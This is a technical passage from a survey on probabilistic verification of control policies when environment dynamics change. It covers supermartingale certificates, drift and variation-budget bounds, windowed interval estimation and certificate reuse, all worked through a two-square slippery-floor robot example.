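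*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* replaces cells and Lipschitz constants with a solver that searches for a state violating a certificate condition and, if it finds none, proves that none exists. This avoids the margins that make cell checks pessimistic. The method's probability bounds were at least comparable to those of older symbolic methods on every benchmark, and it handled some models that they could not. But Badings and colleagues point out that such solvers do not scale to large networks.

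### Few variables, independent disturbances, known dynamics

As in reachability analysis, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Splitting only the cells that fail helps, but in Badings and colleagues' preliminary test with four variables and a 99.99% threshold, only five of ten seeds succeeded, with runs of up to 90 minutes. The state space must also be bounded, and the noise must be either bounded or independent across variables, so that the verifier can compute the weights in step 4.

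All the certificates for discrete steps assume that each disturbance comes from the same known distribution, regardless of what came before, but wind does not behave this way. When gusts occurred independently in 10% of steps, the cart's risk of falling within eight steps was one in 100,000, because a fall took five gusts in a row. If gusts still occur in 10% of steps, but a gust follows another gust with probability 0.9, the risk is 0.1 · 0.9⁴, or about one in 15. The modeller can fix this by adding the current weather to the state, but the state then has one more variable.

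The dynamics must also be known, including a Lipschitz constant for them. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) relaxes this requirement by allowing unknown parameters within given ranges. It treats each parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, and looks for one certificate that is valid for all parameter values. The automated method requires polynomial dynamics and policies, which excludes ordinary neural networks, and it was tested on random walks. When the method also constructs the policy, that policy may depend on the parameters, so its user has to know their values. The parameters also have to stay constant during a run.

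The two-square certificate shows how sensitive a proof can be to the dynamics. It tolerates a fall probability of just under 0.023 instead of 0.02. Suppose the floor gets wetter, so that a "fast" step advances with probability 0.85, stays put with 0.10 and ends in a fall with 0.05. The expected next values are then

0.85 · 0.5 + 0.10 · 1 + 0.05 · 20 = 1.525 on the first square and

0.85 · 0 + 0.10 · 0.5 + 0.05 · 20 = 1.05 on the second.

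Both expected next values are above the current values of 1 and 0.5, so the certificate fails. No other certificate can prove the threshold of 0.95, because the true probability of success is now 0.892. Lowering the value of the fallen state from 20 to 8 gives expected next values of 0.925 and 0.45, both below the current values, which still proves a threshold of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

The new certificate also covers every milder floor in the interval model, because the wettest floor gives the highest expected values on both squares. Like the interval guarantee, it holds even if the floor changes during the crossing, because the proof requires only that the value fall on average at each step. The main condition applies to one state at a time, so a change confined to one part of the state space leaves the checks elsewhere valid. VeRecycle, a method for reusing certificates, relies on this property.

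## What it means for an environment to change, and what can be proved about each kind of change

Interval guarantees and supermartingale certificates tolerate some change, but neither can show that the floor, wind or traffic will stay within the limits the proof assumes. Most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and Marzari and colleagues list non-stationarity among the field's open problems.

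The word "non-stationary" has a second meaning in probability theory, which Wibowo and colleagues keep separate. A process is stationary in this sense if its probabilities are the same whenever observation starts. The position of a robot crossing a floor that never changes is non-stationary, because the robot always begins on the first square and is almost never there ten steps later. For a proof, the important question is whether the transition function *P*ₜ itself changes.

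A dirty camera or a worn motor also alters the induced Markov chain, even if the floor stays the same. New starting states may lie outside the set the proof covers. Wibowo and colleagues found no study in their selection that tested a change in sensors or in the execution of actions.

Even when only the dynamics change, "non-stationary" covers very different situations. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) describes each one by what changes, how the change unfolds over time and what evidence of it the agent receives. *NS-Gym* (2025), a simulation framework, sorts earlier work partly by whether the agent knows of the change and whether the change is bounded, and a proof made in advance depends above all on that bound.

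### Why a guarantee about the future needs an assumption

Suppose engineers have measured the two-square floor for 30 days and want a guarantee for day 31 from those measurements alone. The argument that they cannot have one goes as follows:

1. Two floors, A and B, can have identical transition probabilities through day 30. Floor A then stays as it was. On floor B a pipe bursts, and from day 31 a "fast" step ends in a fall with probability 0.30.
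2. Measurements through day 30 have the same distribution on both floors. Any procedure that turns them into guarantees therefore produces a given guarantee equally often on A and on B.
3. On day 31 the robot succeeds with probability 0.957 on floor A and 0.454 on floor B. The claim "at least 0.95 on day 31" is true on A and false on B.
4. If the procedure has confidence 1 − δ on every floor, it makes this claim on B with probability at most δ. By step 2, the same limit applies on A.

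With δ = 0.05, the procedure withholds the claim at least 95% of the time, even on the floor that never changes. More measurements from the same 30 days do not help, because step 2 holds for any number of them. To do better, the engineers have to make an assumption about change that rules out floor B.

The argument does not rule out claims that are true on both floors, such as "at least 0.45". But a worse leak would make that claim false too, so if the damage has no limit, the only safe threshold is zero.

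The same reasoning applies to choosing actions. In an example from *Dynamics of Hidden Learning Structure* (2026), an action *a* between −1 and 1 has the value *a* − *a*² in one future and −*a* − *a*² in the other. Choosing 0.5 gains 0.25 in the first or loses 0.75 in the second. Every action except 0 loses in at least one future. Choosing at random does not help, because an action's average value over the two futures is −*a*², which is never above zero. So no rule based on the shared past can guarantee a gain in both.

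*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) bounds the errors that an idealised predictor will still make, without assuming that the future resembles the past. However, calculating the bound requires knowing how the environment will continue, which is unknown. The bound depends on the length of the description that someone who had seen the past data would need to specify the true environment. This description is short if the future resembles the past, and almost as long as it was before any data were seen if the future is very different.

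### Adding time to the state

One reply is that non-stationarity is only a matter of how the state is defined. If the state includes the date, then "first square on day 30" and "first square on day 31" are different states, and one fixed transition function describes both.

Adding time to the state is a mathematically correct way to make the model stationary. In *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) accept this and call the step trivial when an agent can replay the same episode many times. They point out that when the experience happens only once, the agent cannot explore along the time axis. There is no data from day 31 yet, so the enlarged model is stationary, but the probabilities in all its future states are unknown.

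The enlarged model also needs far more data. The method in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) estimates a separate distribution for every combination of state, action and time step. For two squares, two actions and 1,000 steps, that makes 4,000 distributions instead of four.

Adding time helps when the change follows a repeating pattern. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a signal that is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times. A predictor that ignores time can't get its error rate below 0.5. One that alternates between two rules approaches the best possible error rate of 0.2, even without advance information that the distribution keeps changing. The paper's general proof still depends on assumptions about the process that generates the data, and therefore about how it changes.

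It is often better to add the cause of the change than the date. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* models the dynamics as depending on a context variable that changes over time. If that variable is the temperature and the robot has a thermometer, the engineers may have plenty of data from earlier days at −2 °C. They then have to assume that the floor is always equally slippery at a given temperature.

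### Seven kinds of change

The possible assumptions lead to different guarantees:

| Kind of change | Assumption | Example | Possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation within bounds | every *P*ₜ lies in a known set | gusts of limited strength | one threshold, with no expiry date |
| Drift with a limited rate | *P*ₜ moves by at most a known amount per day | a floor that wears smooth | a threshold that falls with time |
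| Limited number or total | at most ℓ changes, or sizes that add up to at most *B* | a tyre with 8 mm of tread to lose | a lasting threshold if the total is small; a number alone gives none |
| Switches among known environments | *P*ₜ is always one of *k* known functions | a road that is dry, wet or icy | the lowest result over all permitted switches |
| Hidden parameter | one unknown environment per episode | a van's load, which differs from trip to trip | the lowest result over all loads, or an average |
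| Change in one region | *P*ₜ stays the same outside a known region | roadworks on one street | the old probability minus the chance of entering the region |
| Change by the agent or an opponent | *P*ₜ depends on what they do | a robot that polishes the floor it drives on | a threshold, if the model includes or limits their influence |

Interval models already cover variation within bounds. The other kinds either reduce to it or need something more.

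### A proof with an expiry date

Suppose the fall probability of a "fast" step is 0.02 on day 0 and rises by 0.001 a day as the floor wears. The probability of staying put remains 0.08, so the probability of advancing falls by 0.001 a day. If the floor does not change during a crossing, the robot succeeds on day *d* with probability

((0.90 − 0.001*d*)/0.92)².

| Day | Fall probability | Chance of success |
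|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.957 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.951 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.936 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.915 |
| 27 | 0.047 | 0.9004 |
| 28 | 0.048 | 0.898 |

Setting the formula equal to 0.90 gives *d* ≈ 27.2, so a guarantee of 0.90 holds through day 27. A guarantee of 0.95 holds only through day 3.

The dates remain valid if 0.001 is only an upper limit on the daily rise, because a slower rise leaves the robot safer. But if the true limit is 0.002, the 0.90 guarantee expires after day 13. A new measurement can extend the guarantee. If it shows a fall probability of only 0.025 on day 20, the guarantee holds through day 42, though the measurement adds its own δ.

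The threshold applies to each crossing separately. A robot that crosses once a day from day 0 to day 27 has about a one-in-eight chance of never falling, even though every crossing meets the 0.90 guarantee.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson give a general definition of limited drift, which requires the distance between *P*ₜ and *P*ₜ′ to be at most *L* · |*t* − *t*′| for every state and action. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. Moving probability to a neighbouring square therefore counts for less than moving the same amount across the room. Their examples are a glider in a changing atmosphere and a vehicle in changing traffic.

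The agent in their paper knows the current transition function exactly but not how it will develop. It plans with a tree search called RATS, which treats the environment as an opponent. At each future time *t*, the opponent may choose any transition probabilities within *L* · (*t* − *t*₀) of those at the present time *t*₀. The worst choice for the agent moves as much probability as possible to the next state with the lowest value. The search also permits some sudden jumps that the drift limit forbids, which can only make the result more pessimistic.

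The test of RATS used a grid with a bridge to a goal on each side of the start and holes beside the bridges. The goal on the right was closer. At first every move worked as intended, but then one or both bridges became slippery. A planner that used the current model for all future steps always went right. RATS went left, where a slip was less dangerous, and its results varied much less between the scenarios. It also had the best average over the worst 5% of runs, ahead of a planner that was given the actual future changes but maximised the average over all runs. RATS lost out when only the left bridge became slippery.

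The computation RATS needs grows exponentially with the depth of the search, which was six steps in this test. The agent also needs a correct model of the current environment at every step, which is hard for a robot to have if it learns about the floor by driving on it.

Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, bound how far drift can move the best achievable discounted reward. Their bound has separate terms for the total drift, for changes in its speed, and for moments when the best action switches. They also derive a range of drift within which the best value moves by at most a chosen ε, which roughly indicates how long a previously computed value remains accurate to within ε.

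The bound weakens quickly as the horizon grows because it divides the total drift by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. For a steady drift of 0.001 with no switches, it limits the movement to 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, those limits are 1% and 10% of the largest possible value.

A bound on the best value does not guarantee the value of a policy that someone has already verified. In the two-square example, the best action is "slow", with a success probability of 0.967. If only "fast" steps become riskier, the best value does not change, but the success probability of the policy that always picks "fast" drops below 0.90 on day 28.

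### A limit on the total change

A variation budget limits the sum of all changes but not their timing. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define the budget for transitions as

*B* = Σₜ max ‖*P*ₜ₊₁(· | *s*, *a*) − *P*ₜ(· | *s*, *a*)‖₁,

where the maximum is over all states and actions, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in the individual probabilities. Each day of wear on the two-square floor uses 0.002 of the budget, 0.001 for the rise in falls and 0.001 for the drop in advances.

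With a total budget of 0.054, the fall probability cannot exceed 0.047, whether the floor wears down over a month or overnight, so the 0.90 guarantee holds indefinitely. A small budget therefore reduces to variation within bounds. A large budget allows a dangerous change on the first day, as does limiting only the number of changes, because a single change can make the floor icy.

Cheung and colleagues instead use the budget to bound dynamic regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and what it would collect if it followed the best policy for the current environment at every step. For a learner that relies on recent data, the bound grows with the fourth root of the budget and with *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of steps. If the budget stays the same, the bound on average loss per step shrinks as *T* grows, but reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps.

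A low regret is compatible with a serious accident, since the bound concerns only the total. The proof also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. The fallen state in the two-square example violates this assumption, as does any other damage that nobody can undo. (Safe exploration needs bounds on regret and on safety violations together.)

Cheung and colleagues also show how recent data can mislead a learner. In their example, the agent can always move between two states in a single step, but the action required keeps changing. An unlucky agent keeps trying the wrong one. When it pools its last *W* observations, it concludes that the move takes about *W* steps, although one step was always enough. Their algorithm corrects for this by allowing a wider range of probabilities than the statistics alone justify.

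### Known environments and hidden parameters

If the environment switches among a few known versions, a verifier can compute the policy's worst result when an opponent picks the version at every step. The water moving about the ship's deck was an example. If the probabilities of the switches are also known, the verifier can add the current version to the state and use ordinary model checking.

In some environments, a hidden parameter stays fixed during each episode and changes only between episodes. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) compares two guarantees for this case. The universal guarantee is for the worst environment, and the prior guarantee is an average over environments, weighted by how likely each one is.

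Suppose the policy succeeds with probability 0.957 on dry floors and 0.892 on wet ones, and nine floors in ten are dry. The average is 0.950, so the policy meets a threshold of 0.95 under the prior guarantee. The universal guarantee is only 0.892, which is the relevant figure for anyone who has to use a wet floor.

For a fixed policy without memory, checking each environment in turn is enough. Finding the best policy is harder, because a good policy can use what happens early in the episode to work out which environment it is in. Bordais and Raskin illustrate this with a card game. A deck contains two copies of one card and one of another, and a player may draw as often as she likes before guessing which card has two copies. If she starts 75% sure that card 2 has two copies and then draws card 2, she becomes 86% sure. With enough draws, her chance of winning comes as close to 1 as she likes,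 but it never reaches 1.

This works only if the hidden environment stays fixed. The player's uncertainty then never grows on average, and Bordais and Raskin use this fact to show that an algorithm can approximate both guarantees to any precision. The algorithm needs memory polynomial or exponential in the size of the model, depending on how the input encodes the probabilities. Most questions of this kind are undecidable for hidden states in general.

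Some guarantees for hidden parameters limit only how often unsafe steps occur. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the risk of an action that the shield accepts and ε is the share of steps in which it finds no acceptable action. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the bound is just under 3%. Like other per-step bounds, it still allows an accident to become almost certain over a long run.

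### Change in one place

If a change affects only a known region, the old and new environments behave identically until the robot enters that region, so the change can affect only the runs that enter it. Suppose a warehouse robot succeeds with probability 0.957 and enters an aisle under repair in 2% of runs. It will still succeed with probability at least 0.937, whatever happens in the aisle. This reasoning gives no useful bound for the second of the two slippery squares, because every successful run has to cross it. The engineers need limits on the new probabilities at that square.

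In the worst case, updating a policy after a local change to the environment takes almost as long as computing it from scratch. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, study changes that only move probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state. They prove that over a long sequence of such changes, keeping even a rough estimate of the best value up to date takes time almost proportional to *S* · *A* · *H* per change, where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is on the order of a million operations per change.

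The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that no algorithm for a basic problem in logic is much faster than trying every combination. New actions take much less computation to handle than changed probabilities. An extra action can only raise the best value, and Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose time per new action does not depend on the number of states.

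The hardness result concerns the best policy, so it does not rule out a quick recheck of a fixed policy. If the task has a deadline and the change affects one state at a single time step, the verifier can compute the change in the policy's overall expected outcome by multiplying the probability of reaching that state at that step by the change in the expected outcome from that state onward.

### Change that the agent or an opponent causes

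All the previous kinds of change can happen regardless of what the agent does, and some results, such as those of Cheung and colleagues, assume that the environment varies independently of the policy. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes how deployment can break such an assumption. Past data may predict congestion on a network link accurately, but the predictions become incorrect once operators use them to reroute traffic.

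If the engineers know how the agent affects its environment, they can include the effect in the model. Suppose each crossing polishes the floor and raises the fall probability by 0.0001. The 0.90 guarantee then lasts for about 272 crossings, which is 27 days for a robot that crosses ten times a day. Adding a second robot with the same schedule cuts this to 13 days. The guarantee therefore has to be stated in crossings, because an expiry date calculated for one robot would be too late if a second were added.

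An opponent is harder to model because its behaviour can depend on the policy. Drivers who learn that a self-driving car always gives way may start to cut in front of it more often than they did in the data used for the proof. An interval guarantee covers this change only if the new behaviour stays within the intervals. Engineers therefore need a reason to believe that it will, and data from before the car's deployment cannot provide one.

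## Estimating probabilities from data that may be out of date

The intervals in an interval model of the slippery floor usually come from counting. If the robot takes 26,500 "fast" steps and falls 530 times, the estimated probability of a fall is 530/26,500 = 0.02. Computing a sound interval from these counts is routine if the floor never changes, but after a change the interval can exclude the current probability of a fall for a very long time.

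### From counts to intervals

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. For *N* independent samples, a frequency *p̂* and a true probability *p*,

Pr(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*N*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the permitted error δ gives an interval of *p̂* ± ε, with

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*N*).

An estimate of a probability is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if, with confidence 1 − δ, the true value is within ε of it. Estimating one probability to within 0.01 at 99% confidence takes ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500 samples. Halving the error takes four times as many.

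A model contains many probabilities, and a proof needs all of their intervals to be right at once. The chance that at least one of *m* intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error rates, so each interval gets an error rate of δ/*m*. The robot that always picks "fast" has three possible outcomes on each of two squares, which makes six transitions and raises the requirement to about 35,500 steps on each square. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use a ten-by-ten grid with 1,450 transitions, where the same precision takes about 62,900 samples of every state-action pair. (As printed, the paper's formula divides the width of the interval by the number of transitions, instead of the error rate. With six transitions, that would shrink ±0.01 to ±0.0017, which the data don't support.)

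If every interval has a half-width of 0.01, robust value iteration gives the two-square robot a guarantee of (0.89/0.92)² ≈ 0.936.

### Sampling runs, and checking more than once

Statistical model checking estimates the answer to a verification question from samples. For a fixed policy, it can be enough to count the successes in 26,500 complete runs, which gives the success rate to within 0.01. When the policy has not been fixed, tools learn the transition probabilities instead. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the tool samples the MDP, infers an interval MDP, solves it, and collects more data if the resulting bounds are too far apart.

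A 99% confidence interval has a 99% chance of containing the true value when the sample size is fixed in advance. A tool that recomputes the interval after every batch of data, and stops when the result looks good enough, has many chances to be wrong, so the 99% guarantee no longer holds. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if standard intervals are recomputed indefinitely, they can be certain to exclude the true value at some point. They find this flaw in most earlier work, including that of Suilen and colleagues.

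One remedy is to divide the allowed error rate δ among the checks, for instance by giving the *i*-th check an error rate of 6δ/(π²*i*²). These rates never add up to more than δ, however many checks there are. For δ = 0.01, the interval at the tenth check is then 40% wider than an ordinary one at the same sample size. A confidence sequence does better because it takes into account that successive checks share most of their data. It provides an interval for every sample size, and with confidence 1 − δ all of them contain the true value. With such sequences, Kueffner and colleagues needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. Their proofs assume fixed transition probabilities, and they leave changing ones to future work.

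### A jump in the probability

Suppose the fall probability jumps from 0.02 to 0.05 just after the first 26,500 steps, and the engineers go on pooling all their data. The probability of staying put remains 0.08, so the robot's true chance of success drops to 0.894 and the guarantee of 0.936 is false. The interval for a fall typically develops as follows:

| Steps since the jump | Interval from all data | Contains 0.05? |
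|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 to 0.030 | no |
| 26,500 | 0.028 to 0.042 | no |
| 100,000 | 0.039 to 0.048 | no |
| 212,000 | 0.043 to 0.050 | only just |
| 300,000 | 0.045 to 0.050 | yes |

The old data put the estimate below 0.05 by 795/*N*, where *N* is the total number of steps and 795 is 26,500 times the jump of 0.03. The half-width of the interval is about 1.63/√*N*. The error shrinks faster than the half-width, so the interval eventually includes 0.05, but only once *N* reaches about 238,600. That takes about 212,000 further steps, eight times the amount of old data.

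A tighter confidence interval makes this problem worse. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every probability, so it requires more samples than necessary for rare events. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count and would estimate a probability of 0.02 to within 0.01 from fewer than 2,000 samples. But because it is much narrower, it would exclude 0.05 for roughly two million steps after the same jump.

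Hoeffding's inequality still holds here, because it requires the samples to be independent but not to have the same probability. When the probabilities differ, the interval covers their average over the samples. After 26,500 steps on each floor that average is 0.035, and the interval from 0.028 to 0.042 contains it, although the fall probability was not 0.035 on any day. Suilen and colleagues write that PAC guarantees "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes. More exactly, they become guarantees about the past average, which is of little use to a robot that has to cross the floor now. Shields built on learned intervals have the same problem, as do methods such as conformal prediction that are calibrated on past data.

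### Sliding windows

The simplest way to limit the influence of old data is to delete it with a sliding window, which keeps only the latest *W* samples. With *W* = 26,500, the interval typically takes about 17,700 steps after the jump to reach 0.05, instead of 212,000, and is wrong until then.

Gradual change is harder to handle because even the newest data are slightly out of date. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the error of a windowed estimate into two parts. The statistical error comes from having few samples and shrinks as the window grows. The drift error is the gap between the window's average and the present value, and a longer window can make it larger.

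Suppose the fall probability can move by at most one millionth per sample. The average over the window then lags behind the present by at most about *W*/2 millionths, and the total error at 99% confidence is:

| Window | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.052 |
| 5,000 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| 13,800 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| 50,000 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
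| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.055 |

The best window holds about 13,800 samples, and its error of 0.021 is as large as the probability the engineers want to estimate. An estimate of 0.02 therefore means only that the fall probability is between 0 and 0.041.

Waiting for more data doesn't help, because the window discards old samples as fast as new ones arrive. The smallest achievable total error in this calculation is proportional to the cube root of the drift per sample. Mazzetto and Upfal cite the same rate for learning classifiers under drift, where it is known to be the best possible. To reduce the error to 0.01, the drift per sample would have to be one ninth as large. Nine robots that pool their counts would achieve this, since the floor would change only a ninth as much between samples.

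Ornik and Topcu (2019), in *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use all the data instead of a window. They compute the most likely history of the probabilities, assuming these never change faster than a known limit. If the limit is zero, the result is the ordinary estimate from pooled counts. The method produces a best guess and a measure of uncertainty that guides exploration, but no confidence interval.

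### Windows that set their own length

The best window depends on the drift rate, which is usually unknown. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses a window without knowing that rate. It starts with the latest sample and keeps doubling the window while the estimates from the shorter and longer windows agree to within statistical noise. A larger difference indicates drift, so the algorithm keeps the shorter window. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error.

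*Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) studies a similar method, ADWIN, which shortens its window when the older and newer parts differ too much. The paper shows that, with high probability, the window grows to the order of *b*^(−2/3) samples, where *b* is the drift per sample. For a drift of one millionth, that is 10,000 samples, close to the best length calculated above.

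Neither result yields a usable interval, because the error bound includes the unknown drift. The algorithm can pick a nearly optimal window without being given the drift, but its user can't tell how large the remaining error is. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) explains that the data can't be used to estimate this error because, when every sample comes from a slightly different distribution, there is only one sample from each.

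### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen and colleagues designed a different kind of interval, which can move and even widen when new data contradict it. Each transition has a lower bound *L*, an upper bound *U* and two strengths, *n*_low and *n*_high, which express how many samples the current interval should count for. After *N* new samples, of which *k* took the transition, the bounds become

*L*′ = (*n* · *L* + *k*)/(*n* + *N*) and *U*′ = (*n* · *U* + *k*)/(*n* + *N*).

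If the new data fit the old interval, *n* is the high strength. Otherwise there is a prior-data conflict, and *n* is the low strength, so the old interval counts for less. The method checks the upper and lower bounds for conflict separately. The upper bounds are in conflict if any outcome was more frequent than its upper bound, and the lower bounds are in conflict if any outcome was less frequent than its lower bound.

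For example, a fall might have a probability interval of 0.01 to 0.03, with strengths of 500 and 2,000, while the other two outcomes have wide intervals. If the next 500 steps include 25 falls, their frequency is 0.05. This conflicts with the upper bound for a fall, which rises to (500 · 0.03 + 25)/1,000 = 0.040. The data don't conflict with any of the lower bounds, so the lower bound for a fall moves less, to (2,000 · 0.01 + 25)/2,500 = 0.018. After two more such batches, the interval is about 0.030 to 0.048. Over the same 1,500 steps, the upper end of the pooled Hoeffding interval would have risen only from 0.030 to 0.031.

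How fast the intervals adapt depends on a cap on the strengths, which the example assumes. Without the cap, both strengths grow by *N* with every batch. If they start at 5 and 10, as in the paper's experiments, then after 26,500 samples they are 26,505 and 26,510. A conflict then has almost no effect, and the first conflicting batch would raise an upper bound of 0.030 only to 0.0304. A lower cap makes the intervals adapt faster but converge more slowly when nothing changes.

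The paper tests this on a chain of 30 states. One action advances the agent to the next state with probability 0.95 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.05. A second action has these probabilities reversed, and a third has an even chance of either. The task is to reach the last state in as few steps as possible. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trajectories, the experimenters swap the first two actions' probabilities, so that the best action becomes the worst. An agent that always picks the right action needs about 69 steps on average, while one that sticks to its old choice after the swap would need about 6 × 10³⁷ steps.

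Of the three methods tested, only linearly updating intervals found the best policy both before and after the swap, and they found it sooner with a lower cap. The other two methods were point estimates and the intervals of UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm, both with similar caps. Suilen and colleagues left out PAC intervals because of the loss of meaning mentioned above. The agent also had to occasionally try actions that seemed worse, or it might never have noticed that they had improved.

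This fast adaptation came without a coverage guarantee. If the environment never changes, the intervals converge to the true probabilities, a result the paper credits to Walter and Augustin, but the paper gives no probability that they contain the true values at any particular time. That probability can be low. For example, 26,500 samples from a floor with a constant fall probability of 0.02 shrink the paper's initial interval of 0.0001 to 0.9999, with strengths of 5 and 10, to a width of only 0.0004. That is less than half the standard error of the estimate, and the interval contains 0.02 with a probability of only about 17%. In the paper's experiments without a change, the performance predicted from the intervals was usually a safe underestimate, but the exceptions mean that a proof can't rely on it.

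### Adaptation and coverage together

A confidence set built from recent data can account for drift if we assume a limit on how much the probabilities change. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) studies how to choose among many small MDPs that change over time. It counts transitions within a sliding window of *w* episodes and widens each confidence set by *wV*/*T*, where the variation budget *V* limits the total change over all *T* episodes. If the change is spread evenly, the widened set contains the current probabilities with high probability, but a single jump that used the whole budget would exceed the added term. The sliding-window learner in *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) has no such term in its confidence bonus and accounts for drift only in the regret analysis.

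The widened interval gives a usable guarantee for the two-square robot. If every probability drifts by at most one millionth per sample, and a 1% chance of error is split across the six transitions, the best window holds about 15,200 samples per square and the margin of error on each probability is 0.023. The guaranteed probability of success for a crossing that starts now is 0.909, compared with 0.957 if the estimated probabilities were exact, so drift and limited data together lower the guarantee by about five percentage points.

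*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) assumes that the environment changes only at known moments between deployments, and that each change affects only a small share of the model. Its algorithm chooses a separate history for each state-action pair. It starts with data from the current deployment and adds earlier deployments, most recent first, as long as a single distribution is compatible with all the confidence sets so far. Transitions that have not changed therefore keep their long histories. A test with 50 states and 4 actions compared this method with using one history length for the whole model. Separate histories reduced the loss of reward by 65% when each change affected one reward and one transition distribution, and by 28% when each change affected four of each.

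The coverage proof applies only to histories without changes. If a change is too small to distinguish from noise, the algorithm may pool data from before and after it, and the confidence set may then exclude the present value. Maity and colleagues bound the error in terms of the time since the last change, which the learner doesn't know, and their overall guarantee concerns average reward. The set built from the current deployment alone covers the present probabilities, because nothing changes within a deployment, but it uses no earlier data.

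Restarting a confidence sequence periodically requires no limit on drift, but the guarantee again covers only an average, in this case over each window between restarts. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this method to check whether an updated model performs worse than its predecessor, with a restart every 2,000 data points and a permitted error of 5%. Under smooth drift, the restarted intervals missed the window average in 0.01% of cases, while intervals that never restarted missed a moving average in 6.3%. Under sudden bursts of change, the rates were 6.5% and 15.6%. The restarted intervals exceeded the permitted 5% because some bursts were shorter than the window.

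*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) likewise bounds only how well a model has predicted the system so far. The drift limit behind the robot's guarantee of 0.909 has to come from outside the data, for example from the known wear rate of a floor coating. If a pipe bursts, the limit no longer holds and the guarantee may be false. A monitor such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) can still raise an alarm once enough steps contradict the intervals.

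## Carrying a proof over to a changed environment

If a robot's environment changes after its policy has been verified, for example because a burst pipe wets the floor, engineers can measure the new environment and verify the policy again, but this leaves them without a guarantee until they finish. Sometimes they can use the old proof to derive a weaker guarantee, which may take less than a second to compute. To do so, they must know either where the environment has changed or that the new environment comes from the same distribution as others they have sampled.

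### Unknown dynamics in a known region

*VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) starts with a policy and a supermartingale certificate *V* that proves a reach-avoid threshold ρ. The dynamics then change in an unknown way inside a known region and stay the same everywhere else. For example, a spill could make a robot slide, slow it slightly or stop it for good. The problem is to find the highest threshold, up to ρ, that the same certificate proves for the same policy under every possible change in the region.

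The answer depends only on ρ and *m*, the lowest value of *V* in the region. If *m* is at least 1, the surviving threshold is

ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/*m*).

If *m* is below 1, no threshold survives.

To show that ρ′ survives, Lutz and colleagues go through the certificate's conditions again. Those on the starting and unsafe states don't involve the dynamics, and a lower threshold only makes them easier to meet. That leaves the expected drop at each step:

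- **Outside the region**, the drop depends on the values of *V* and on where a single step leads. Neither has changed, so the drop is the same as before, even if the step ends inside the region.
- **Inside the region**, *V* is at least *m*, which is at least 1/(1 − ρ′). The certificate requires a drop only below that level, so the new dynamics don't matter.

To show that *V* cannot prove more, they consider a robot that freezes as soon as it enters the region. *V* then stays constant instead of falling, so the certificate is valid only if every value in the region is at least 1/(1 − ρ′). This means that ρ′ can be at most 1 − 1/*m*. (Engineers can leave target states out of the region, because the task ends on arrival.)

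The formula treats every visit to the region as a failure. A run can enter the region only by reaching level *m*, which happens with probability at most 1/*m*. The guarantee therefore also holds if the whole region becomes unsafe.

### The warehouse and the two squares

The paper's example is a robot in a warehouse with nine rooms, numbered 0 to 8 in three rows of three. One policy takes it from room 4, in the middle, to the adjacent room 5 without touching a wall, with a threshold of 0.88. Water then spills in room 2, which borders room 5 but is not on the robot's route.

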